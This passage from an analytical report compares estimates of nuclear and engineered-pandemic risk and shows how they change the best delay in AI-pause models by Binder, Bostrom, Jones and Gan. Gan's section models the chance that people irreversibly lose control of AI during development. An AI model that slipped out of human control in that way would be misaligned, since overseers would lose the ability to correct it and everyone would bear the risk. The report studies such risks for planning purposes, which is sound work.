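Suppose that the chance of any nuclear use is 1% a year, that 30% of uses grow into a large war, and that 1% of large wars lead to extinction or a collapse without recovery. The chance of a large war is then 0.3% a year, close to the Metaculus forecast and to Rodriguez's figure for the United States and Russia. The existential hazard is

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00003

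or 0.003% a year, about 0.3% per century. This is three times Ord's estimate, because his chance of war is much lower.

In the next table, only the chance of no recovery from a large war varies. The last column gives the best wait under Binder's formula if AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and all the other non-AI dangers stay at Ord's odds, which total 0.090% a year.

| Share of large wars that count as the loss | Nuclear hazard, per year | Nuclear risk per century | Best wait |
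|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 31 years |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.3% | 31 years |
| 10% | 0.03% | 3.0% | 28 years |
| 100% | 0.3% | 26% | 17 years |

Raising or lowering the chance of no recovery by a factor of ten gives a hundredfold range for the nuclear hazard. This barely affects the wait, because the other risks Ord estimates are so much larger. A narrower range would be hard to justify. Estimates of the chance of war can draw on eight decades of experience, a list of close calls and several surveys of specialists. Estimates of famine can draw on climate and crop models, which scientists can partly test against volcanic eruptions and forest fires. But there has never been a worldwide collapse of industrial civilisation, so estimates of recovery rest on analogies with much smaller disasters and on judgements that few people have spent much time on.

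### Counting collapse as the loss

The bottom row of the table applies if an analyst counts any worldwide collapse as the loss and assumes that every large war causes one. The 1% chance of no recovery then drops out of the multiplication, so the hazard rises a hundredfold. If only half of large wars caused a worldwide collapse, because industry kept running in countries far from the fighting, the hazard would be 0.15% a year, fifty times the rate for wars without recovery.

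Which rate to use depends partly on what the analyst values. The 80,000 Hours interview cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of 99% of people because it would also prevent all future generations. Anyone who agrees has a strong reason to use the lower rate. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a war that killed 5 billion of them would be more than half as bad as extinction, even if later generations rebuilt.

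Even an analyst who cares only about the long run shouldn't treat a collapse with recovery as harmless, since the rebuilt civilisation would still have to develop superintelligent AI safely. Let *c* be the yearly rate of collapse and *R* the chance of recovery. Let *p* be the chance that an AI launched now would be aligned, and *p*₂ the chance that one launched by the rebuilt civilisation would be. A collapse replaces a chance of success *p* with *Rp*₂, so in Binder's condition it has the same effect as an extinction hazard of

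*d* = *c*(1 − *Rp*₂/*p*)

With *c* at 0.3% a year, *R* at 99% and *p* and *p*₂ both at 80%, the rate is the original 0.003%. If the rebuilt civilisation were poorer or more divided and had only a 72% chance of success, the rate would be 0.033%. That lower chance of success would add about ten times as much to the rate as the chance that there is never a second attempt.

A war could also make survivors more cautious. If they then had an 84% chance of building AI safely, the formula would give a negative hazard, and the risk of a war that kills billions would become a reason to wait longer. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason to give the deaths themselves some weight in the model.

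## Engineered pandemics: from past outbreaks to future weapons

Engineered pandemics account for 37% of the non-AI hazard in Ord's table, compared with about 1% for nuclear war. An engineered pandemic begins when a pathogen modified by people escapes or is released on purpose. Ord put the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30, or 0.034% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated the yearly risk in several ways, with results ranging from about two-thirds of Ord's figure down to a twenty-thousandth of it.

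The high estimates come from asking people directly how likely extinction is. The low ones come from multiplying the frequency of past attacks or accidents by a guess at how often one would kill everybody. Engineered pandemics make up most of the non-AI risk, or close to it, if an analyst uses the high estimates, but leaving them out doesn't change the answer if the low ones are right.

### What natural epidemics have done

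Historical records contain one to five pandemics per century, with an average of three, according to *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes*. The average rose from two per century in earlier times to four in the past 300 years, though better records may explain some of the increase.

Very deadly pandemics are much rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that the 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people, roughly 3% of humanity at the time, and that the sixth-century plague of Justinian killed 25 million, over 10%. If the Black Death also killed more than a tenth of the world's people, there have been two pandemics on that scale in almost 1,500 years, or 0.13% a year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about a tenth of that rate for a natural pandemic that deadly. Their lower rate is reasonable, since medicine has improved and their question counted only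 deaths within five years.

Neither plague came close to ending humanity. The worst losses Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite were among Native American peoples after Europeans arrived, such as the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their population. These peoples had no immunity, and several diseases often struck them at once. A pandemic that killed 98% of people today would leave about 160 million alive, some 2,000 times the number below which Rodriguez thought extinction might become more likely than not. Disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians, but the only mammal Millett and Snyder-Beattie list is a rat from Christmas Island.

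Natural selection also offers some protection, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread. In a companion paper that the Future of Life Institute summarises, Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency.

### Three methods in one paper

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest figure comes from the 2008 Oxford conference survey, whose median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Over the forecast's 92 years, that is 0.022% a year. They liked the survey because it asked about extinction itself, but thought the answers subjective and unreliable. Their cost calculations use a range of 0.05% to 2% for this method. The low end is the respondents' estimate for natural pandemics, so the range is not a margin of error for engineered ones.

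The next method starts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's estimate of a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that American research on potentially pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic. Gryphon's report judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gave a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic, and they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. The resulting existential risk is between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year.

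They call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately conservative. If it were 1 in 100, both ends of the range would be a hundred times higher. But the risk can't exceed the chance of a laboratory pandemic, so even if every such pandemic ended humanity, the low end would be only 0.016% a year, less than the survey's figure.

Their last method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law. Under the version they use, the probability that an event kills more than *x* people is

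*P* = 1/*x*ᵃ

where *a* is an exponent estimated from the record. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, *a* is about 0.5, so an attack that kills more than 100 people is ten times rarer than one that kills at least one. The square root of 5 billion is about 71,000, so one attack in 71,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so deadly an attack leads to extinction, which gives 1.4 in a million a year.

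The exponent for war is 0.41, estimated from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, and about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war starts roughly every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of these extreme wars, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. That gives an extinction risk of 5 in 10 million a year.

| Method | Chance of extinction per year |
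|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.022% |
| Terrorism, power law | 0.00014% |
| War, power law | 0.00005% |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse, high end | 0.00008% |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse, low end | 0.0000016% |

The highest figure is almost 14,000 times the lowest. The tournament's forecasters were similarly divided. The biorisk experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens comes to 0.013% a year, not far below the survey's estimate, while the superforecasters' median comes to 0.00013%, almost the same as the result of the terrorism calculation.

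The choice of estimate also changes the advice that Millett and Snyder-Beattie can give governments. They calculate that spending to prevent a biological extinction is good value, even for policymakers who care mainly about the near future, if the yearly risk is above 0.01%, and only the survey's figure is that high.

### Why past death tolls are a weak guide to extinction

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* points out that nobody can use past frequencies to estimate the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people, because there has never been one. Fitting a power law to smaller events gets around this by assuming that the same pattern holds for enormous ones. The largest chemical or biological terrorist attacks injured or killed some thousands of people, so the pattern has to hold for events up to a million times larger.

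Over that distance, a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the estimate. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack with more than 5 billion deaths nine times less likely. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only lethal attacks would cut their terrorism estimate by a factor of about 40.

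The formula also has no upper limit on deaths. Under the formula, more than three-quarters of attacks with over 5 billion deaths would kill more people than are alive today, so taken literally, it implies that such an attack would usually cause extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead assume a 10% chance of extinction, a guess not derived from the data.

Fitting a heavy-tailed distribution (one in which very large events are rare but not vanishingly so) to past epidemics can give badly misleading estimates of extinction risk. The tournament's teams mostly thought that natural epidemics killing over 1% of humanity had occurred at a rate of about 0.3% a year. If epidemic deaths followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, an epidemic that killed everyone, a hundred times as many people, would be ten times rarer, at 0.03% a year. At that rate humanity would have had only a 5% chance of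 surviving the 10,000 years since farming began. An exponent of 1 gives 0.003% a year and a 74% chance. There are so few very large epidemics on record that it would be hard to tell which exponent fits better, yet the two give extinction rates that differ tenfold.

The true curve might fall more steeply at the far end than the record suggests, because the last few million people live in remote places or have rare genetic resistance. Or it might fall less steeply, if somebody designs a pathogen to reach them.

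### The case for a high figure

Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard their historical calculations as conservative because they leave out technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk. If the cost and expertise required fall far enough, attackers may gain a lasting advantage over defenders. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity about a 50% chance of extinction, largely because of such technologies. Over a century that would be 0.69% a year, about twenty times Ord's rate for engineered pandemics.

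*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, an essay on the site jefftk.com, makes a similar argument about who might carry out an attack. It predicts that a catastrophic attack will take less and less knowledge, talent and resources, and notes that the number of graduate students capable of one has been rising quickly even without AI. Past terrorists mostly wanted political results, which killing everyone would not achieve. As more people become capable of such an attack, some of them will eventually have stranger aims.

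Suppose the hazard is proportional to the number of people able to cause such a pandemic, and that this number doubles every ten years. (The doubling time is illustrative, since nobody has measured it.) If the hazard starts at the 0.00014% a year from the terrorism calculation, it adds up to 2% over a century, the same chance that the 2008 respondents gave. The survey could then be roughly right about the century, and the historical record roughly right about today. A ten-year delay starting now would add only about 0.002% of risk, a hundredth of what the survey's average rate implies.

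The tournament's forecasts suggest a different path. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts them into average yearly rates for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity.

| Period | Engineered: superforecasters | Engineered: experts | Natural: superforecasters | Natural: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% | 0.06% | 0.21% |
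| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

The experts' rate for engineered pathogens nearly doubles after 2030 and then falls to a seventh of its peak. If they were right, a delay of two or three decades starting now would cover the most dangerous years. They may have expected vaccines and early detection to catch up with the threat by 2050. But the fall could also reflect how people answer such questions, since a forecaster who has written 8% for 2050 may feel that 10% is high enough for 2100.

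Some possible dangers have no precedent. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. They feared that the immune systems of people and many other species would largely fail to recognise them. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away. The warning included no probability that a delay model could use. But a rate based on past attacks may be too low, because it gives no weight to organisms like this. The length of a pause in AI also matters, since a five-year pause would probably end before anyone could build mirror bacteria, while a thirty-year pause might not.

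Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty about a tiny risk usually raises the estimate of it. Someone who trusts the historical calculations but allows a 1% chance that the survey's 0.022% is right must put their average estimate at 0.00022% a year or more, which is above every historical figure in the paper. The reasoning is sound, but any alarming number could raise the estimate in the same way, and the result depends entirely on the 1%.

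### The case for a low figure

The philosopher David Thorstad, who has argued in a series of blog posts that many estimates of existential risk are inflated, doubts that biological risk deserves a figure close to Ord's. One of his reasons is that it is hard for a pathogen to reach everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves list much the same obstacles. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to spread to remote populations, overcome rare resistance and stay ahead of detection and treatment. Even one that infected 95% of humanity and killed everyone it infected would leave about 400 million people alive.

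The usual reply is that someone designing a pathogen can aim for a combination of traits that natural selection works against. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that each of the worst traits exists in some known disease, but no known disease has them all. That makes the combination conceivable, but it doesn't show that anyone could produce it, or that the resulting disease would reach every island and research station. People who count a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe have a better reply, because a pandemic could cause such a collapse while leaving millions alive. They have to argue that the survivors would never rebuild, and Rodriguez's work on nuclear war gives some reason to doubt that.

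Thorstad also points out that very few people want humanity to die out. States have had most of the money and skill, and they want to survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases of actual or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, none of which came remotely close to threatening the species, and no evidence that any state had tried to build an extinction weapon. A few small groups did want extinction but lacked the ability to cause it, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons for that purpose.

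Extinction need not be anyone's goal, however. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that deterrence could give states a reason to develop or deploy weapons this dangerous if the world became less stable or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, broke down. They add that a war between great powers could increase the pressure to use them. This route to extinction seems more plausible than an attack by a cult, but a government that wants to deter its enemies also has strong reason to protect its own population, so a disaster short of extinction is more likely.

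The number of people who could carry out an attack also depends on how hard biological weapons are to make. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that the weapons are difficult to produce and that AI may not change this much in the near term.

Finally, Thorstad objects that the published evidence is thin. The high figures do seem to rest on a few sources. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, an academic review of several global dangers, takes its figures for extinction by pandemic from the 2008 survey and from Ord. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate also comes from the survey. A reader who finds 2% or 3% in several places may therefore be seeing the same few judgements repeated.

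Biosecurity specialists publish little because a detailed argument for a high risk could help somebody carry out an attack. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents others from checking the argument. Outsiders can reasonably give the specialists' worry some weight, but much less than they would give a calculation they could follow.

### A forecast for a single year

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, which is easier to judge than the chance of extinction. The median expert put it at 0.3%. This is the appropriate figure for the non-AI hazard, and it is already an annual probability. The experts' median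 rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done by April 2025.

The 0.3% may include some risk from AI, since the forecasters gave it as their overall estimate for 2028 and could have allowed for some help from chatbots. It is also probably too low an estimate of the risk during a pause that stopped only superintelligence, because people would still be using today's models.

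A later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, got the same median but found wide disagreement. It asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The definition includes laboratory leaks as well as attacks. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

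The respondents then learned that, in a trial, language models had not measurably helped novices with laboratory work. Among those who answered again, the median estimate fell to 0.2% and the spread narrowed. Estimates moved more than they had during the 2022 tournament's long debates, perhaps because the forecasters now had a result to react to as well as one another's arguments.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If that estimate and the 0.3% are both right, lone attackers account for about half of the total risk, and groups, states and accidents account for the rest.

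### From 100,000 deaths to everyone

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would have to kill 80,000 times as many to kill everyone. Estimates of how often a deadly pandemic would cause extinction depend on how deadly it already is, whether people designed the pathogen, and most of all who is estimating. The 2008 respondents' medians imply that 1 in 5 engineered pandemics that killed a billion people would cause extinction, compared with 1 in 100 natural ones. In the 2022 tournament, biorisk experts' medians imply that 1 in 10 engineered pathogens that kill over 1% of humanity would cause extinction, while superforecasters' medians imply 1 in 400.

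Forecasts of the average death toll give a separate check on how often an engineered epidemic could cause extinction. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates an increase of 0.85 percentage points in the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If 1 in 1,000 such epidemics killed everyone, those alone would bring the average to 8 million. An average of 1.4 million means that at most about 1 in 5,700 could do so, unless the calculation left out the worst cases.

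The table multiplies the experts' 0.3% by various shares. The last column gives the best delay under Binder's formula if AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using Ord's estimates for all other non-AI risks.

| Share of epidemics that end humanity's prospects | Engineered-pandemic hazard, per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00003% | 36 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003% | 36 years |
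| 1 in 100 | 0.003% | 35 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03% | 31 years |

To reach Ord's 0.034% from this starting point, about one in nine epidemics that killed 100,000 people would have to end humanity's prospects. That is hard to believe of epidemics in 2028. Ord's figure is an average over a century, so it could still be right if attacks become much more frequent or much deadlier in later decades, but it would then be too high for a delay that starts now.

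The table's waits differ by only five years because Ord's odds for unforeseen and other human-made risks keep the total high whatever estimate is used for engineered pandemics. That estimate matters far more if an analyst leaves out those two categories as too speculative. With only natural risks, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage in the total, the best wait is 64 years, and adding engineered pandemics at Ord's odds cuts it to 40. If Ord is right about engineered pandemics, waiting 64 years instead of 40 lowers the overall chance of success from 98.2% to 97.6%.

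## Delay models that count another cost of waiting

Estimates of nuclear or pandemic risk affect a delay model's result only if the model includes them, and several prominent models don't. Bostrom's 2026 working paper counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today. Two economists count the growth that people give up by stopping AI, or the danger from an AI system that a company is already running. Each of these is much larger than Binder's assumed hazard of 0.1% a year, so adding that hazard hardly changes the result.

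### Ordinary deaths as the hazard

Bostrom judges timing only by the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view extinction is bad because it would kill everyone now alive, and the loss of all later generations doesn't count. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and treats this as a constant death rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is 25 times Binder's rate. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate *m*₁ of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

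He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure doesn't mean that people should launch at that level of risk, because they could wait for the risk to fall.

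To find the best date, suppose that the AI risk *p* shrinks at a rate *r*. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after *t* years, are

*E* = (1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. *E* is highest when the AI risk has fallen to

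*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost Binder's stopping risk with the ordinary death rate in place of the non-AI hazard. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a stopping risk of 18.6%, and Binder's gives just under 1%.

The table shows some of the best delays in Bostrom's simplest timing model.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
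|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years in the top right cell, apparently by mistake, since his formula gives 31.) Delays are short when safety progress is rapid, because the work is soon done. They are usually short when progress is very slow too, because people would die while waiting for little extra safety. Delays are long only when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

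Other assumptions about what people value change these dates by a few years. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if people value each additional year less the longer they already expect to live.

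### What an existential hazard adds

Bostrom gives no figure for existential risk from causes other than AI. Adding one is simple, because a catastrophe that kills everyone raises each person's chance of dying by the same amount. The next table adds various levels of non-AI risk to his 2.5% and compares the results with those of a model that counts only humanity's survival, as Binder's does. In both models, AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year.

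| Non-AI hazard, per year | Best wait, counting only survival | Best wait, counting ordinary deaths too |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 9.4 years |
| 0.001% | 81 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.01% | 59 years | 9.3 years |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 9.1 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 6.8 years |

Binder's 0.1% figure for non-AI existential risk shortens the delay in Bostrom's model by about four months, but in the survival-only model that risk is the only cost of waiting. Someone who accepts Bostrom's values can therefore ignore most of the disagreement between Ord and the superforecasters about the size of the risk.

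The two kinds of model also count different events. If a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, and survivors fail to recover from 1% of such wars, the existential risk is only 0.003% a year. But the risk of such a war adds about 0.18 percentage points to the average person's yearly chance of dying, sixty times as much, because the 5 billion die whether or not civilisation recovers. Including this risk would shorten Bostrom's 9.4-year delay by about half a year. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would also count in his model but hardly at all in Binder's.

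### Whether 2.5% is the right death rate

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. The rate is this low because people mostly die when they are old, and the world's median age is only a little over 30. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die during a ten-year wait, compared with about 7% at today's rate.

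In his timing equation, the gain from waiting a little longer depends on the death rate at that moment. Using a death rate of 0.75% in the stopping rule lowers the acceptable AI risk from 18.6% to 6% and, if the risk starts at 50%, lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 20 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait on his assumptions should lie between 9.4 and 20 years. This correction changes the result far more than adding a plausible existential hazard does.

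Under the same rule, the answer depends heavily on age. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should accept a launch once the AI risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so they have nothing to gain for now from accepting any risk. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier launch dates. He also argues that the best date for society moves earlier if policymakers give extra weight to the worst off.

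### A more dangerous world just before the launch

Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build the system, and safety research advances at a moderate pace. In the second, the system exists but its developers hold it back. Safety improves very quickly for the first weeks or months of this phase, because researchers can study the system itself. It keeps improving quickly for about another year, then more slowly. The best pause in the second phase is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, shortening the first phase would also help, because the rapid safety progress would start sooner. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

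He also considers the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous once such a system is close, because less advanced AI might help people make bioweapons or provoke a major war. He doubles the death rate in the second phase to 1 in 20 a year and reports that the best pauses become only modestly shorter. The increase of 2.5 percentage points a year is 25 times Binder's entire hazard. In the simple model, with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the same doubling would cut the wait from 9.4 to 4.3 years. It has less effect in the two-phase model because most of the safety gains come early, so the best pause is already short.

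Bostrom also tries the reverse, in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. This lengthens the pauses, but not dramatically, partly because he discounts the future at 3% a year. At 1.5%, people would wait much longer in the cases where the AI risk stays high. Non-AI medicine could therefore affect his result more than any non-AI catastrophe. He suggests that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

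### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. But Haggstrom's description has some basis, because many of the calculations favour speeding up development until the system exists.

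Most critics attacked the choice to count only existing people. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse that view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive does well.

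Another reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 19.6 years and lowers the AI risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so a modest sacrifice allows a long delay. A small concern for future generations changes the result much more than a small existential hazard does.

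A further objection is that adding up life-years ignores how they are distributed. Bostrom remarks that the AI risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his go/no-go rule would approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that abhorrent, but it is less clear that they would feel the same about a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds.

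Some readers thought 1,400 years was an arbitrary number, and one wrongly claimed that assuming a million would make Bostrom's formula imply that we should launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Even with endless life after the launch, the wait in the 50% case falls only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because people still have to survive the launch. A stronger complaint is that Bostrom leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch could lead to such a future, the acceptable risk would be lower than his formula gives.

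### Lost growth as the cost of stopping

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats the cost of stopping AI as forgone income. In his simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of extinction, *δ*. Society decides how many years to run AI before stopping. Jones uses values of 1% and 2% for *δ*, which he says are "completely made up".

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings, *g*, is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. Society should stop when

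*v* = *g*/*δ*

At a 1% risk the right-hand side is 10, so people should keep running the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, they run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as economists also commonly assume, they stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. At a 2% risk the right-hand side is 5, already below 6, so they should never start.

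AI is the only threat to humanity in this model, so stopping AI is perfectly safe. But adding a constant non-AI hazard wouldn't change the stopping date. Jones discounts future welfare at a fixed yearly rate, and an outside hazard would raise that rate. The rate applies equally to what people gain from another year of AI and to what they risk, so it cancels.

The hazard matters only if AI would reduce it. Suppose that people discount the future at an illustrative 1% a year and face a non-AI hazard of 0.1% a year, which launching AI could remove. Removing the hazard would raise the value of the future by 10%, enough to justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 9%. With a hazard of 0.01%, the limit would be about 1%. These figures compare launching with never launching, so an option to wait would lower the acceptable risk.

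Jones finds that one benefit, longer life, can justify large risks even when extra consumption quickly loses its value, because extra years of life are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. Bostrom's paper largely explores that case. He describes Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model, which adds economic growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. Both additions make stopping more attractive, since people would still get richer while the AI became safer. Neither addition accounts for dangers from sources other than AI.

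### The danger of an AI already in use

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a later stage, when a company already has an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed it would take 18 months to get from there to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes that estimate, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catastrophe here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI, so nuclear wars and pandemics from other causes fall outside the definition. The monthly hazard is

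*λ* = (*h* + *ks*) exp(−*K*)

where *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, *s* is the speed of those steps, and *K* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* change as AI becomes more capable. (These are simplified symbols.) Gan calls *h* state hazard, following Bostrom's distinction, but it comes entirely from AI, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard covers every technology.

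A pause removes the risk from new development steps but not from the existing model. At the start of the 18 months, the existing model's risk is 0.235% a month, or 2.8% a year, which is 28 times Binder's non-AI hazard. A 12-month pause at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, because the safety knowledge gained protects every later model. Including Binder's hazard would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk over the same year, so leaving it out makes no practical difference. The benefit of pausing shrinks as AI advances. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause after about month 16 raises the total risk, because the existing model is by then very dangerous and little risky development remains.

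Non-AI risk becomes important for a much longer pause. After a little over three years of safety research at the same rate, the danger from the first model would fall below Binder's 0.1% a year. Without any non-AI hazard, each additional month of an early pause would lower the total risk, so the safest pause would never end. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, Gan's equation gives a safest pause of about seven years, and with 0.01% it gives about nine. These figures assume that safety research never has diminishing returns, which few people would accept over seven years.

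Gan limits delay to 12 months, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up. He also counts what customers lose when a company moves computing power into safety research. In one policy, the company spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development path a year late, putting all its spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than he assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

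## Why the estimates differ and what that does to the recommended delay

Converted to annual rates, estimates of non-AI risk run from about 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 300. Much of this spread exists because people were answering different questions, but even estimates that answer the same question differ by up to several hundred times. How much these differences change the best launch date for AI depends mainly on how fast safety research reduces AI risk. If research cuts AI risk by 10% a year, a tenfold difference in non-AI risk moves the best launch date by about 23 years. If research works ten times as fast, the same difference moves the date by about two years.

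The table lists the estimates. Where a source gave a probability over a long period, the annual rate in the last column was calculated for this report. The tournament's numbers come from Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Estimate | Event counted | Horizon | Who judged, and how | Original figure | Non-AI rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
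| Survival record (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | Extinction from natural causes | Past 200,000 years | Statistical bound from humanity's survival | At most 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.0011% or less |
| Past bioterrorism (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | Extinction through biological terrorism | One year | Curve fitted to past death tolls | 1.4 in a million a year | 0.00014% |
| Nuclear chain | Extinction or unrecovered collapse after nuclear war | One year | Three illustrative guesses, multiplied | 1% × 30% × 1% | 0.003% |
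| Nuclear chain, stopping at war | Large nuclear war | One year | Two illustrative guesses, multiplied | 1% × 30% | 0.3% |
| Ord, all non-AI causes | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | One philosopher's judgement | 8.7% | 0.091% |
| Ord, without unforeseen and other human-made risks | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Same | 3.6% | 0.037% |
| Ord, also without engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Same | 0.32% | 0.0032% |
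| Ord, if people do no more than now | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Same | About double | 0.18% |
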